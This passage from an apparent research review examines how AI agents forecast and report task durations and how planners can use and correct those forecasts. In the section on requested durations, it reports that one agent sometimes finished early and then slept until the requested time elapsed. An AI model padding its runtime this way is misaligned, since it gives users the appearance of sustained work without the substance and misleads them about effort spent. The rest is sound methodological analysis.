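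A model can also convert one form into another before it answers. If it settles on a median of 60 minutes and a log standard deviation of 0.7, it can calculate any quantile or probability from those, and the form of the question will not matter. Few people could do this in their heads. But models don't always do this when the prompt gives them less help. The chat models in Michael and colleagues' study gave probabilities that no single sensible probability distribution could produce, and some older models seem to have ignored the level of certainty in the prompt.

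The coaching in the *OpenEstimate* prompts is therefore the most plausible explanation for the null result, probably because it led the models to do this conversion. The sample was large enough to rule out an effect as large as the one bins had on people, but not a small one. The form may still have no real effect on language models, but the evidence for that is weak because it comes from two older models and three similar forms.

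### A fair test on task times

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko have already done the most demanding part of a fair test by running 222 tasks without a time limit. Comparing the forms would need only new forecasts. Forecasting each task five times in each of three forms would take 3,330 short sessions per agent, fewer than the 4,100 sessions in their experiment on wording.

Each form should be asked in a fresh session. One session would ask for the duration that the agent is equally likely to finish within or exceed, so that the point estimate is a median. Another would ask for five quantiles, and a third for the probability of finishing by each of several times. The prompts should use the same task description and give the same amount of advice. Running every form with and without coaching would test the explanation for the null result. Switching off the models' reasoning where possible would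 show whether they convert between forms before answering.

Choosing the horizons is harder. If the researchers used half and double the actual runtime, the agent could guess the answer from the middle of the list. Horizons based on the agent's own point estimate would reveal that estimate in a session that is supposed to be independent of it. It is safer to use the same list for every task, such as 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512 minutes, because that list depends on neither the runtime nor the estimate. However, most of these horizons will be uninformative for any one task.

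**From answers to curves.** The quantiles and the probabilities both give points on a curve, which the researchers can join up on a logarithmic time scale. Sometimes the points will be out of order. Suppose an agent gives these probabilities:

| Finished within | 32 min | 64 min | 128 min | 256 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | 20% | 60% | 46% | 90% |
| Repaired | 20% | 53% | 53% | 90% |

The stated curve crosses 50% three times, at about 54, 105 and 136 minutes, so it has no clear median. A standard repair replaces the two conflicting values with their average, which puts the median at about 60 minutes. The researchers should also report the number and size of the repairs. Otherwise the probability form would look better than it is, because nobody using an agent would see the repaired answers.

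Repairs should be rare if the agent sees all the horizons together. In Prophet Arena, models give probabilities for all of an event's outcomes at once, including nested ones such as whether bitcoin will pass $200,000 or $220,000. The probabilities of neighbouring outcomes were in a consistent order between 90% and 99.9% of the time, depending on the model. But users often ask about only one deadline, so the test should also include sessions with a single horizon.

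The researchers could turn point estimates into curves by measuring the errors on half of the tasks and applying them to the other half. They should correct the quantiles and probabilities in the same way, or the point estimates would have an unfair advantage.

The CRPS, calculated on the logarithm of time, can score all three forms, and its average converts to the same scale as the deviation factor. On the bug-fix curve, the accurate forecaster gets 1.75 when it gives only its median and 1.48 when it gives its whole curve. The overprecise forecaster's curve gets 1.55, only slightly worse than the accurate forecaster's, so the researchers should also report coverage.

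Some runs may stop before the agent succeeds, because of a crash or because someone gives up. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) points out that it may then be impossible to tell whether an upper bound was correct. A run that stops at 100 minutes shows that the task was not done within 60 minutes, but not whether it would have been done within 120. Dropping unfinished runs would remove many of the longest tasks and make the forecasts look too long. Researchers should compare the forms on the same runs and treat unfinished runs the same way for each form.

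**What 222 tasks can show.** A coverage near 80% has a standard error of

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 222) = 0.027, or 2.7 percentage points.

If the results for two forms were independent, the standard error of the difference between them would be 3.8 points, and the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 11 points at the 5% significance level. Using the same tasks for both forms reduces the standard error, because both ranges will miss the runtime on some of the same tasks. If, on 16% of tasks, only one form's range contains the runtime, the standard error falls to 2.7 points and the detectable difference to about 7.5.

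That is enough to detect an effect like the 18-point gain that Soll and Klayman got by asking people for each bound separately. Detecting a 5-point difference would take about 500 tasks. These figures are optimistic because the 222 tasks come from only 18 benchmarks, and an agent that misjudges one task in a benchmark may misjudge the others in the same way.

Repeating a question does not make up for a shortage of tasks. When Andrews and Sarkar repeated their questions, the answers hardly varied. Repeats are still useful because they show how much of the difference between two forms is random variation between sessions.

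A list of horizons may still distort the result by acting as an anchor, even if it is the same for every task. A list that ends at 512 minutes may lead an agent to treat long runs as common. In Andrews and Sarkar's study, a model's forecasts for the next day were more coherent when the prompt's introduction mentioned the next three days than when it mentioned two, although the question was the same. Researchers could measure the list's effect on task forecasts by giving half of the sessions a list from 4 to 2,048 minutes.

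Rounding affects some forms more than others. On the bug-fix curve, rounding the 95% quantile from 190 minutes to three hours hardly matters, because 94% of tasks finish within three hours. But the chance of finishing within 256 minutes is 98%, and an agent that rounds to the nearest 5% will say 100%, which rules out any longer run and removes the curve's upper tail. Asking for probabilities to the nearest 1% would help, unless the agent rounds them anyway.

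Earlier answers left in the conversation could hide a difference between the forms or create one. An agent that can see its estimate of 60 minutes may build its range around that number and then choose probabilities to match. It may also put too much confidence in its own numbers. When Kim and Kang had models rate wrong answers without saying who had written them, the models gave their own about 4 points more confidence than another model's. But users often ask for an estimate first and then ask how sure the agent is. Separate sessions could ask the questions in that order, with the answers kept apart from the main comparison.

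## Reports of time spent and of human task length

An agent that has just fixed a bug might tell its user, "That was about two hours of work." This could mean that the agent spent two hours, that it would need two hours to do the job again, or that a person would have needed two hours. A log can show how long the agent spent. The agent can only forecast how long a repeat would take. Usually nobody finds out how long a person would have taken, because few people redo finished work.

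### How long the agent took

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra how long they had taken on 23 AgentTime tasks. Ten were multiple-choice science questions from GPQA Diamond, and the other 13 were longer jobs that needed tools. Ten of those 13 came from CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce published research. Each agent answered about its own finished runs, twice in each of five conditions.

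| Condition | What the agent had to go on |
|---|---|
| Oracle | The finished session, its usual tools and a tool that gives the elapsed time |
| Native | The finished session and its usual tools |
| Context-only | The finished session, with all tools switched off |
| Replay | A transcript of the session, including the model's reasoning |
| Scrubbed | The transcript without the reasoning, timestamps or other time cues |

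The agents' answers were almost exact with the elapsed-time tool, and only slightly worse when the agents had no tools or when a transcript replaced the session. Without the time cues, Sol's deviation factor rose from 1.07 to 5.38, and Fable's and Astra's rose to about 2.6. Astra had been nearly exact with the time cues, but the published increases imply that Fable had already been off by a factor of about 1.4.

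The agents did no worse when they had only a transcript to read, so they were probably working out the duration from written evidence rather than from an internal trace of how long the session had lasted. Every transcript that Ofengenden and Andriushchenko examined contained time cues, such as test reports ending in "Finished in 2.34s" and file listings with dates, and many agents searched their own transcripts for clock readings. Giving one model's transcript to another model would test this explanation directly. If it is right, the second model should do about as well.

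Most of Sol's large error comes from the science questions. On the 13 longer tasks, the deviation factors without time cues were 2.0 for Fable, 1.7 for Sol and 1.4 for Astra. The averages over all 23 tasks imply that Sol was off by a factor of about 24 on the science questions, Astra by about 6 and Fable by about 4.

The science questions are an odd test, though, because an agent spends most of its time on them reasoning, and the scrubbed transcripts left out the reasoning as well as the timestamps. The model therefore had little more than a question and an answer to go on. The prompt also specified minutes, so an agent that answers "1" for a 15-second run is off by a factor of four. The longer tasks are a fairer test, and on those the agents' estimates were typically within a factor of two without any timestamps.

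Astra at first gave no number in 29 of its 46 scrubbed answers, so the researchers had to ask again for a best estimate, while Sol always gave a number. Declining to answer is arguably better when the evidence is missing, but it does not improve a model's deviation factor.

In an earlier study of 200 runs in each harness, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko compared the agents' reports of time spent with a much cruder measure, the number of events visible in the transcript. On a logarithmic scale, the event count had a correlation with runtime of 0.91 in Claude Code and 0.52 in Codex, compared with 0.86 and 0.48 for the agents' reports. The event count therefore tracked runtime about as well as the reports did. However, the count still has to be converted into minutes, and the study did not establish whether the reports contain information that the count lacks.

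The correlation of 0.48 is hard to reconcile with Sol's deviation factor of 1.07, unless all the runs took nearly the same time. The agents in the earlier study evidently relied less on the timestamps in their logs. So an agent may not base its report on such evidence even when it is available.

### Reports without a clock

The models in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* had no time cues. Immediately after each task, Garikaparthi showed the model the task and its response and asked how many seconds the response had taken. GPT-4o's estimate was 42 seconds for tasks that took 8, and GPT-5's was 32 seconds for tasks that took 19. OLMo3-7B's was close, at 30 seconds for tasks that took 27, but Garikaparthi reports no correlation between its estimates and the actual times. Finishing two tasks also did not make the models meaningfully better at judging which had taken longer.

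The six jobs with tools gave the models more past work to base their reports on, but this barely improved accuracy. GPT-5 forecast about 8 minutes for cleaning up some old code, took 67 seconds, and then reported that it had taken about half an hour. Over the six jobs, its deviation factor works out at about 9 for forecasts made before the work and 7 for reports made afterwards.

GPT-4o underestimated the length of its four runs of about ten minutes, reporting roughly half a minute or less for each. Those runs probably hit a time limit, and nothing in the follow-up prompt showed that there had been a wait. Because GPT-4o also greatly overestimated the time it spent on short responses, no single correction factor would fix its reports.

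### How long it would take again

Token use varies so much between runs of the same task that even an exact report of one run is a weak forecast of the next. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ran each task only once per agent without a time limit, so their data cannot show how much runtimes vary.

Suppose an agent's run times for the bug fix vary as much as the example curve. The ratio between the times of two independent runs then has a log standard deviation of 0.7 × √2, or about 1, and the times typically differ by a factor of 2.2. If the only evidence is one run that took 60 minutes, the 90% range for the next is about 12 minutes to 5 hours.

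The estimate also depends on whether "again" means in the same session or in a new one. An agent that still has the finished fix in its session could repeat it in seconds, but an agent in a new session would have to find the bug first.

### How METR measures human time

METR gets most of its human times by paying professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks. They have about five years of experience on average, generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and try to finish as quickly as possible. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks.

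METR thinks these times are probably too long for someone who does similar work every day, because the contractors start without any background on the project. Leaving out failed attempts may lower the times, since the people who would have taken longest are the most likely to give up. The geometric mean also tends to be lower than the ordinary average.

METR then uses the human times to calculate an agent's time horizon. It fits a curve for how the agent's chance of success falls as the human time t gets longer, which can be written as

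P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ),

where k sets how steeply the chance falls. At t = h the chance is 50%, and h is the agent's 50% time horizon.

The formula does not include the agent's own runtime. If a company ran the same model at half the speed, the agent's horizon would stay the same unless it started hitting METR's time limits. A two-hour horizon therefore means that the agent succeeds on about half of the tasks that take people two hours. METR doesn't publish exact times for agents, because these vary so much with the provider and the setup.

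The time a task takes people is also only a rough measure of how hard it is for a model. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Asking a model how long a person would take

Paying people to do tasks is expensive, so some researchers instead ask a language model to estimate how long the tasks would take a person. In Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), Claude read 100,000 conversations and estimated how many hours a competent professional would have needed for the same work. The average estimate was about 1.4 hours.

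Anthropic checked Claude's estimates on 1,000 tasks from open-source software projects that had recorded both the developers' initial estimates and the time they spent. Claude saw only each task's title and description.

| Estimates by | Rank correlation with recorded time | Correlation on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shown ten examples | 0.39 | 0.48 |

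Anthropic describes Claude as only slightly worse than the developers, which is fair for the rankings. The gap is larger on the log scale, where Claude's estimates account for about 21% of the variation in recorded times and the developers' for about 45% (the squared correlations). The developers also knew the code, and some may have made the work fit their estimates, as the project leaders with an accuracy bonus did.

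Claude's estimates were too high for short tasks and too low for long ones, so they understated how much longer some tasks are than others. As with the agents' forecasts of their own runtimes, some of this compression would appear even in the best possible estimates. With a correlation of 0.46, those would rise only about 1.6-fold when the true time rises tenfold.

Anthropic also tried different wordings of the question on 1,800 conversations, and the resulting estimates correlated with each other at 0.89 to 0.93. This shows that Claude's estimates are consistent but doesn't establish that they are accurate. The check against recorded times is better evidence of accuracy, though it covers only software and Claude had much less to read than a whole conversation.

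### Newer checks

METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used 5,305 transcripts of seven METR staff members' work with Claude Code. GPT-4o condensed the transcripts by summarising the agent's actions but keeping the code changes. From these, GPT-5 estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the work that succeeded. METR also had staff estimates for 34 transcripts. GPT-5's estimates were typically within a factor of two to three of these and mostly higher, and the correlation between the two sets was 0.83 on the log scale.

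This looks much better than Claude's 0.46, but it measures agreement with other estimates rather than with recorded times. A staff member and a model looking at the same finished work may misjudge its difficulty in the same way. Seeing the code should help a model considerably, but 34 estimates from a few colleagues are not enough to measure how much.

*BRIDGE* tested Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 on two sets of tasks, giving them example durations to calibrate against. On software issues that people had sorted into four time categories, from under 15 minutes to over 4 hours, the models' estimates spanned too narrow a range and barely differed between the longer categories. On a set of hacking challenges, the models put the tasks in roughly the right order but consistently overestimated the recorded times. Those times were the first solves in competitions, set by the fastest entrants, so an estimate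 for a typical expert should be longer.

*BRIDGE* itself estimates how long tasks take humans based on which models succeed at each one, using METR's human times to set the scale. On the hacking challenges, 92% of its estimates were between half and double the recorded time. The method avoids asking a model for a duration, but it needs results from many models, and the researchers left out the challenges that every model had failed.

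Other researchers have used model estimates where no recorded times exist. For *WeirdML time horizons*, a blog post about a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks, four models estimated how long a typical AI researcher would need for each of 17 tasks. Their answers sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten. The benchmark's creator had made his own estimates for three of the tasks, and these were 3 to 8 times lower than the models'.

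Based on the models' estimates of task length, Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 38 hours. Adjusting those estimates to match the creator's would reduce that to between 5 and 13 hours. The speed of progress hardly changed, with horizons doubling every 5.7 months instead of every 4.8, because an error that multiplies every duration by the same factor cancels out when comparing models. Model estimates may therefore be good enough for measuring a trend even when the hours are badly wrong.

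Anthropic later compared Claude Sonnet 4.5's success in real use with estimates of how long the tasks would take a person. The model succeeded half the time on tasks estimated at about 3.5 hours when customers used it through their own software, and at about 19 hours in the Claude.ai chat app. METR's figure for the same model was 2 hours. Users choose tasks they expect the model to complete and can correct it along the way, so these figures could differ even if every time estimate were accurate.

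### Adding up the hours

Suppose a developer uses an agent for ten bug fixes and spends 30 minutes of her own time on each. After every fix, the agent reports that the fix would have taken her 60 minutes by hand. The agent's estimates add up to 10 hours and she spent 5, so the estimated saving is 5 hours.

If 60 minutes is only the median and her true time by hand follows the example curve, there is a 16% chance that she would have been faster without the agent on any one fix. The effect on the total depends on whether the agent's errors are independent from one fix to the next or shared across fixes.

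| Errors in the ten reports | Total by hand, 90% range | Time saved, 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 hours | 5 hours |
| A separate error for each fix | 8 to 19 hours | 3 to 14 hours |
| The same error for every fix | 3 to 32 hours | −2 to 27 hours |

Separate errors partly cancel, though the long tail still makes a total above 10 hours more likely than one below it. Errors that the reports share don't cancel. If the agent assumes that she works at half her real speed, all ten reports will be twice too high, which is within the usual error in METR's check, and she will have saved no time. The ten reports look the same in every case, and giving a range for each would still not show whether the errors are shared.

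Calculating time saved also requires knowing how long the person spent with the agent. Anthropic's headline saving of about 80% uses Claude's estimates of both that time and the time the task would take without AI, and it can't include work done outside the conversation. If 18 minutes of chat replaces 90 minutes of work, the saving is 80%. If the user spends another 30 minutes checking the result, the saving falls to 47%.

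METR measured the user's time more directly, by counting the ten-minute periods in which a person typed at least one message. It counted each period once even if several agents were running, because adding up their runtimes would have overstated the time that passed. By this measure, the seven staff members were between 1.5 and 13 times as fast with Claude Code. When METR asked several of them how much faster they had been, all gave estimates lower than the calculated figures.

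METR regards its figures as a soft upper limit on the real gain in productivity, partly because people use agents for work they would otherwise have skipped. One staff member reviewed eight pieces of finished work and judged that about three and a half of them would not have happened without AI. These made up about 47% of the estimated human time. Even an accurate estimate of how long that work would have taken by hand would overstate the time saved.

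Shared errors matter even more when researchers apply such estimates to a whole economy. Anthropic calculated that universal use of current models over ten years would add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth. Across 100,000 conversations, errors in individual estimates largely average out, but a shared error does not. If an 80% time saving is typical and Claude's estimates of how long tasks take people are all double the true times, the 1.8 points would fall to about 1.

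## Using duration forecasts in an agent's plan

Suppose a developer wants the bug fixed before a customer call in 90 minutes, and the agent forecasts that the fix will take 60. On the example curve, there is a 28% chance that the fix will still be unfinished when the call starts. To decide whether to promise the fix to the customer, she needs to know that chance and how much harm a broken promise would do, and the 60-minute forecast includes neither.

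### Promising a deadline and reserving time

Accepting a deadline is a yes-or-no decision, so the developer needs a fixed-horizon probability, p. If keeping the promise is worth G, breaking it costs L, and making no promise costs nothing, then promising pays on average when

p · G > (1 − p) · L, or p > L / (G + L).

If G is $200 and L is $600, she needs a 75% chance, and the actual chance is slightly lower, at 72%. A quantile might not be enough to make this decision. The 80% quantile on this curve is 108 minutes, which shows only that the chance of finishing within 90 minutes is below 80%.

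Reserving time is different because the planner chooses the number of minutes. Say the agent needs a rented test machine. Each minute that the machine stands idle after the fix is done costs a = $1. Each minute that the fix runs over costs b = $4, because another job is waiting. If the planner reserves q minutes and the fix takes T, the cost is

a · max(q − T, 0) + b · max(T − q, 0).

Reserving one more minute wastes $1 if the fix is already done by q, which has probability F(q), and saves $4 if it isn't. Adding minutes is worthwhile until these effects balance:

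a · F(q) = b · (1 − F(q)), so F(q) = b / (a + b).

To choose which quantile of the duration forecast to reserve, the planner should therefore divide the penalty for lateness by the sum of the penalties for lateness and idle time. Here the result is 4/5, so it should reserve the 80% quantile.

| Time reserved | What the number is | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 60 min | Median | $124 |
| 77 min | Mean | $105 |
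| 108 min | 80% quantile | $93 |
| 190 min | Top of the 90% interval | $132 |

Operations researchers call this the newsvendor rule, after a vendor who must decide how many newspapers to buy before knowing how many will sell. The planner's cost is a + b times the quantile loss at the 80% level, so a researcher who scores an agent's 80% quantiles with that loss is also measuring this cost.

The same calculation shows that, at these prices, a twofold bias adds far more to the average cost than ranges less than half as wide as they should be. An agent with the right median but ranges that narrow would give 77 minutes as its 80% quantile, at an average cost of $105. An agent that doubles every duration would give 216 minutes, at a cost of $153, and one that halves every duration would give 54 minutes, at a cost of $134.

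Hospitals face this problem when they book operating rooms. In *Structural Estimation of the Newsvendor Model*, Olivares, Terwiesch and Cassorla (2008) estimated what costs of idle time and overruns would justify the time a hospital had reserved for 258 heart operations. The reservations made sense if an idle minute typically cost 1.6 to 1.8 times as much as a minute of overrun. This was surprising because earlier research on operating rooms suggested that overtime costs more than regular hours.

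Olivares and colleagues therefore also considered whether the forecasts behind the reservations were too short. Operations with more than one procedure overran their reserved time 75% of the time, compared with about 60% for single procedures, which suggests overconfidence about complicated work. Surgeons may also have understated durations to fit their operations into the time available. The reserved times alone were not enough to tell whether the hospital was trying to avoid idle rooms or its forecasts were biased.

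When a planner asks an agent "How much time should I set aside?", the answer mixes a forecast with a guess about the consequences of setting aside too little or too much. If the agent has already added a margin, the planner may add another. Asking for the 80% quantile keeps the forecast separate and leaves the planner to weigh the consequences, which the planner usually knows better than the agent does.

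### Steps in sequence and in parallel

Plans usually have several steps. Suppose the agent has to reproduce a bug, repair it and write a test, and each step has a log-normal duration with a median of 20 minutes and a log standard deviation of 0.7. A plan that lists "20 minutes" for each step adds up to an hour, but if the steps are independent, the median total is about 70 minutes and the chance of finishing within an hour is only about 37%.

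The long tails push the total above the sum of the medians, but the means can be added whether or not the steps are independent. Each step has a mean of 25.6 minutes, so the total has a mean of about 77 minutes. Even a correct mean doesn't give the chance of meeting a deadline.

Adding the steps' high quantiles instead overestimates the total. Each step has a 90% quantile of 49 minutes, so three steps add up to 147. The 90% quantile of the total is only about 122 minutes, because independent steps rarely all run long. A planner who reserved 147 minutes would have about a 95% chance of finishing in time and would reserve more idle time than intended.

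The error from adding the steps' quantiles depends on whether the steps run late for the same reasons. A slow connection to the model delays all three steps, while an obscure bug may delay only the repair. The table shows three cases. The middle row is approximate and assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the logarithms of the step times.

| Relation between the steps | Median of the total | Chance of finishing within 60 min | 90% quantile of the total |
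|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 70 min | 37% | 122 min |
| Partly related | 65 min | 45% | 136 min |
| All slow or fast by the same factor | 60 min | 50% | 147 min |

Adding medians or quantiles is right only in the last row. The simplest way to combine steps is to simulate them with a program that draws a random duration for each step from its curve, adds up the durations, repeats this ten thousand times, and calculates the quantiles or deadline probabilities from the totals. An agent that can run code can do this in seconds, but it needs a curve for each step, so the plan should record at least two quantiles per step instead of a single number.

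Forecasts for parallel steps are easier to combine if they are fixed-horizon probabilities. If three agents work on independent steps, each with a 50% chance of finishing within 20 minutes, the chance that all three finish by then is 0.5³, or one in eight. The median time until the last one finishes is about 35 minutes. To be 90% sure of having all three results, the planner has to wait about 71 minutes, when each agent has a 96.5% chance of being done. Shared delays raise the chance of having everything by 20 minutes, to 50% if all three steps are slow or fast by the same factor.

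### Correcting forecasts from a log

All these calculations assume that the curves are right. Language models' forecasts are mostly too long and their ranges too narrow, but an agent can partly correct both errors by using a log that pairs each forecast with the actual runtime.

The bias should go first. With fᵢ for the forecast and Tᵢ for the actual time of the i-th of n logged runs, the average log ratio is

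m = (1/n) · Σ ln(Tᵢ / fᵢ),

and the corrected forecast is f · eᵐ. For an agent that overestimates threefold, eᵐ is 1/3. If the ratio differs between short and long forecasts, fitting a line to the logarithms of the actual times against the logarithms of the forecasts gives each its own correction.

A reliable correction needs many runs. The agents' errors in AgentTime had log standard deviations of about 1.2, so an average over 20 runs can be off by a factor of 1.7 in either direction. With 100 runs, the factor falls to about 1.3.

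The next step is to correct the widths of the ranges. Suppose an agent's 90% ranges contain 65% of outcomes, and its log errors follow a bell curve centred on zero. A central range that holds 65% of outcomes extends 0.935 standard deviations on either side of the middle, and one that holds 90% extends 1.645, so the ranges need to be 1.645 / 0.935 = 1.76 times as wide on the log scale. A range of 30 to 120 minutes, which is a factor of 2 either side of 60, would widen to a factor of 2^1.76, or about 3.4, giving 18 to 203 minutes.

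Widening intervals before removing the bias makes them much wider than necessary. In the bug-fix example, the biased forecaster's 90% interval is 38 to 379 minutes. Widening alone could bring coverage up to 90%, but the interval would run from 24 to 590 minutes. Removing the bias by halving both bounds gives 19 to 190 minutes, which also has 90% coverage.

Even a very long log won't remove all of the spread. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, each model attempted each software bug four times, and its highest token count for the same bug was about twice its lowest. For four draws from a log-normal distribution, that ratio corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 0.34 in the natural log of token use. So an agent that knew the typical token use for each bug exactly would still need a 90% range extending a factor of about 1.7 above and below that value. Its range for time would probably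 need to be wider, because waiting for tools adds more variation.

### Conformal adjustment

The factor of 1.76 depends on the bell curve. Conformal prediction avoids that assumption by using the ranking of past misses. Epstein and colleagues used it to widen models' stated ranges, and their method carries over to durations if every time is replaced by its logarithm. It has four steps:

1. For each logged run with range lᵢ to uᵢ, calculate the score sᵢ = max(ln lᵢ − ln Tᵢ, ln Tᵢ − ln uᵢ). The score is positive if the runtime fell outside the range and negative if it fell inside.
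2. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest.
3. Take the score in position k, where k is 0.9 · (n + 1) rounded up, and call it s.
4. Divide the lower bound of each new range by eˢ and multiply the upper bound by eˢ.

With 19 logged runs, k is 18. If the 18th score is 0.5, then eˢ is 1.65, and a new range of 30 to 120 minutes widens to 18 to 198 minutes. Without logarithms, the method would widen the range for a two-minute job by as many minutes as the range for a ten-hour one, and could push a lower bound below zero.

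The method works because, if the new run is like the logged ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has an 18 in 20 chance, or 90%, of landing at or below the 18th-lowest logged score. The same reasoning explains why a few remembered cases make a poor range. With fewer than nine logged runs, k is larger than n and the method can't give a finite 90% range.

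Epstein and colleagues applied this to rough-estimate questions, using 500 questions with known answers as the log, and all three models' ranges came close to their target coverage. GPT-4o-mini's average interval score at the 90% level improved from 27.9 to 20.8, so the gain in coverage outweighed the extra width. Conditions were close to ideal, because the log and the test came from the same school competition.

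A planner who cares only about lateness can adjust the upper end alone. This also works with point estimates, so an agent that gives only single numbers can still support decisions that need a quantile, as long as somebody records how long its runs took. To get an 80% quantile, the planner calculates ln(Tᵢ / fᵢ) for each logged run, takes the score in position 0.8 · (n + 1) in ascending order, and multiplies the new forecast by the corresponding ratio. If that ratio is 1.8, the planner reserves 108 minutes for a run forecast to take 60. This resembles the method in which developers recall how far off their past estimates were, but it uses logged results instead of memory.

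### When the log no longer applies

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that the new run could swap places with any logged run without changing the probabilities. Huang, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) write in *Interference-Aware Edge Runtime Prediction with Conformal Matrix Completion* that, for ordinary computer programs, this requires that the order of the runs doesn't matter and that the machines don't change over time. They predicted how long 249 test programs would take on 24 devices, from microcontrollers to desktop computers. Like a planner reserving time, they wanted a time budget that would be long enough with a chosen probability.

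Programs' running times became much less predictable when more programs shared a device, with slowdowns of up to twentyfold. Huang and colleagues therefore kept separate logs for programs running alone and for each number of competing programs. This kept the bounds valid within each group and avoided loosening the bounds for predictable programs to cover unpredictable ones. They could also assume that each program had been observed at least once before, which an agent can't assume about a new bug.

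Agents would also need separate logs for different kinds of tasks. The guarantee holds on average over cases, not for each one, as *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (2022) points out. If half of an agent's jobs are short exam questions and half are coding tasks, its adjusted ranges might contain every runtime for the questions but only 80% for the coding tasks, and still average 90%. Sorting tasks by how long they would take a person wouldn't fully solve this. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, 6.7% of the bugs that experts expected to take under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average bug expected to take over an hour.

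Splitting a log leaves fewer runs in each part, and ranges adjusted with fewer runs are less reliable. The 90% is an average over all the logs a planner might have collected, so the ranges from any one log may contain more or less than 90% of future outcomes. With 19 runs, there is about a one-in-twelve chance that the adjusted ranges will contain fewer than 80%.

The guarantee no longer holds after a change of model, harness or serving speed. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko moved Fable 5.1 from Claude Code to Codex, with a different provider, its runtimes rose by a median factor of 1.7. Those runs had a requested duration, so natural runtimes might shift by a different amount. If the bug fix slowed by that factor and the planner kept the old range, the share of runs exceeding the upper bound would rise from 5% to about 19%. If an upgrade made the agent faster, more runs would finish before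 the lower bound, which is less disruptive but wastes reserved time.

AI companies now release new models every few weeks, so a log can go out of date before it is long enough to be useful. A planner can discard the old runs, or it can keep them, assume the spread of the ratios hasn't changed, and re-estimate only the average from a few new runs. Some methods don't require exchangeability. *Conformal prediction for time series* (Xu and Xie, 2020) describes one for sequential data, but its coverage is only approximate and relies on other assumptions. After a sudden change, it would still need some new runs before it could adapt.

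The planner's choices can also make the log misleading. If a developer launches only tasks with short forecasts, she will tend to pick those whose forecasts are too low. A log of all tasks would understate how often these overrun, but a log of tasks chosen the same way would avoid this bias.

### Telling the agent how long to work

A user can tell an agent how long to spend on a task instead of forecasting how long it will take. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested this on the 222 AgentTime tasks by adding an instruction that began "Please work on this task for a full", followed by a duration. Each agent attempted each task at three requested durations, each typically four times the previous one, such as 1.25, 5 and 20 minutes. The requests ranged from one minute to 60 hours. The deviation factor in the table compares the actual runtime with the requested duration, and "on time" means within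 5% of the request.

| Agent | Deviation factor | On time | Early | Late | Increase in runtime for a 16-fold longer request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.18 | 63% | 3% | 34% | 12.1 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.77 | 39% | 13% | 48% | 5.0 times |
| Fable 5.1 | 2.86 | 4% | 55% | 41% | 1.9 times |

Fable mostly took as long as the task needed, regardless of the requested time. It ran long on 79% of the shortest requests and stopped early on 89% of the longest. It adjusted to the requested time much more on open-ended work, such as optimising a program, where there is always something left to improve. Most of Astra's misses were small overruns. Swapping the harnesses changed these patterns only a little, so the difference comes mainly from the models.

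Fable was the worst of the three at keeping to a requested duration, even though its forecasts of natural runtime were the most accurate. An agent can keep to a requested duration by checking a clock and stopping, but it can't forecast a task's runtime without knowing beforehand how much work the task involves.

An agent that stops on time hasn't necessarily spent all that time working. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko read the transcripts of 49 on-time Astra runs on tasks that needed tools. In 11, the agent was still changing its result or running a necessary job near the end. In 24, it was re-checking earlier work, which may be worth the extra time. In the other 14, it appeared to finish and then ran a command to sleep until the time was up, which isn't. The longest duration requested for a task was typically 16 times the shortest, yet the score was the same at both durations for nearly two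 thirds of tasks and higher at the longest for only about a quarter.

A time request therefore makes the end of the run predictable, but not the result. If Astra is asked to work on the bug for 60 minutes, the developer knows roughly when it will stop, but she still needs the probability that the bug will be fixed by then. An agent told to work for "a full" hour obeys the instruction even if it runs slightly over, so these results don't show how well agents would follow an instruction to finish within an hour.

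An agent that can work for a requested length of time may treat its own estimate as a request once it has written "about 60 minutes" in its plan. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko kept forecasts and work in separate sessions because of this risk. Their earlier study didn't separate them, but GPT-5.5 still finished far sooner than it forecast, so it evidently didn't stretch its work to fill the time. Newer agents that follow requested durations closely might. A direct test would put the agent's own estimate, half of it, double it or no estimate into the plan, and compare the runtimes. Until someone runs that test, a planner should correct forecasts using runs in which the agent saw its estimate in the same way as it will in the planned run.

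### Forecasting what remains

Once work has started, the planner can ask for a new forecast of the time remaining. This is better than subtracting the elapsed time from the first forecast, which would imply that a one-hour task is always finished after 60 minutes. On the bug-fix curve, a fix that is still unfinished after 60 minutes has a median of 36 minutes left. The median rises to 40 minutes after 120 minutes and 47 after 190, because a fix that has already taken that long is probably difficult. These figures are based only on elapsed time, but an agent can also see whether it has found the bug.

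Lin and colleagues built their budget test around repeated questions of this kind. At every turn except the last, they asked the model for a range or the answer "impossible". They switched from asking for single numbers after a pilot study, because a model couldn't use a single number to express uncertainty or warn that the task was about to fail.

An agent that calls a task "impossible" is giving a yes-or-no answer to a fixed-horizon question, with a token limit in place of a deadline. This answer leaves out the probability of success, so the model decides how low that probability has to be before it gives up. The right threshold depends on the user, because continuing is worthwhile as long as the probability of success multiplied by its value exceeds the expected remaining cost. A user with an urgent bug should therefore continue at odds that would make another user stop. If the agent stated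 the probability, each user could apply their own threshold.

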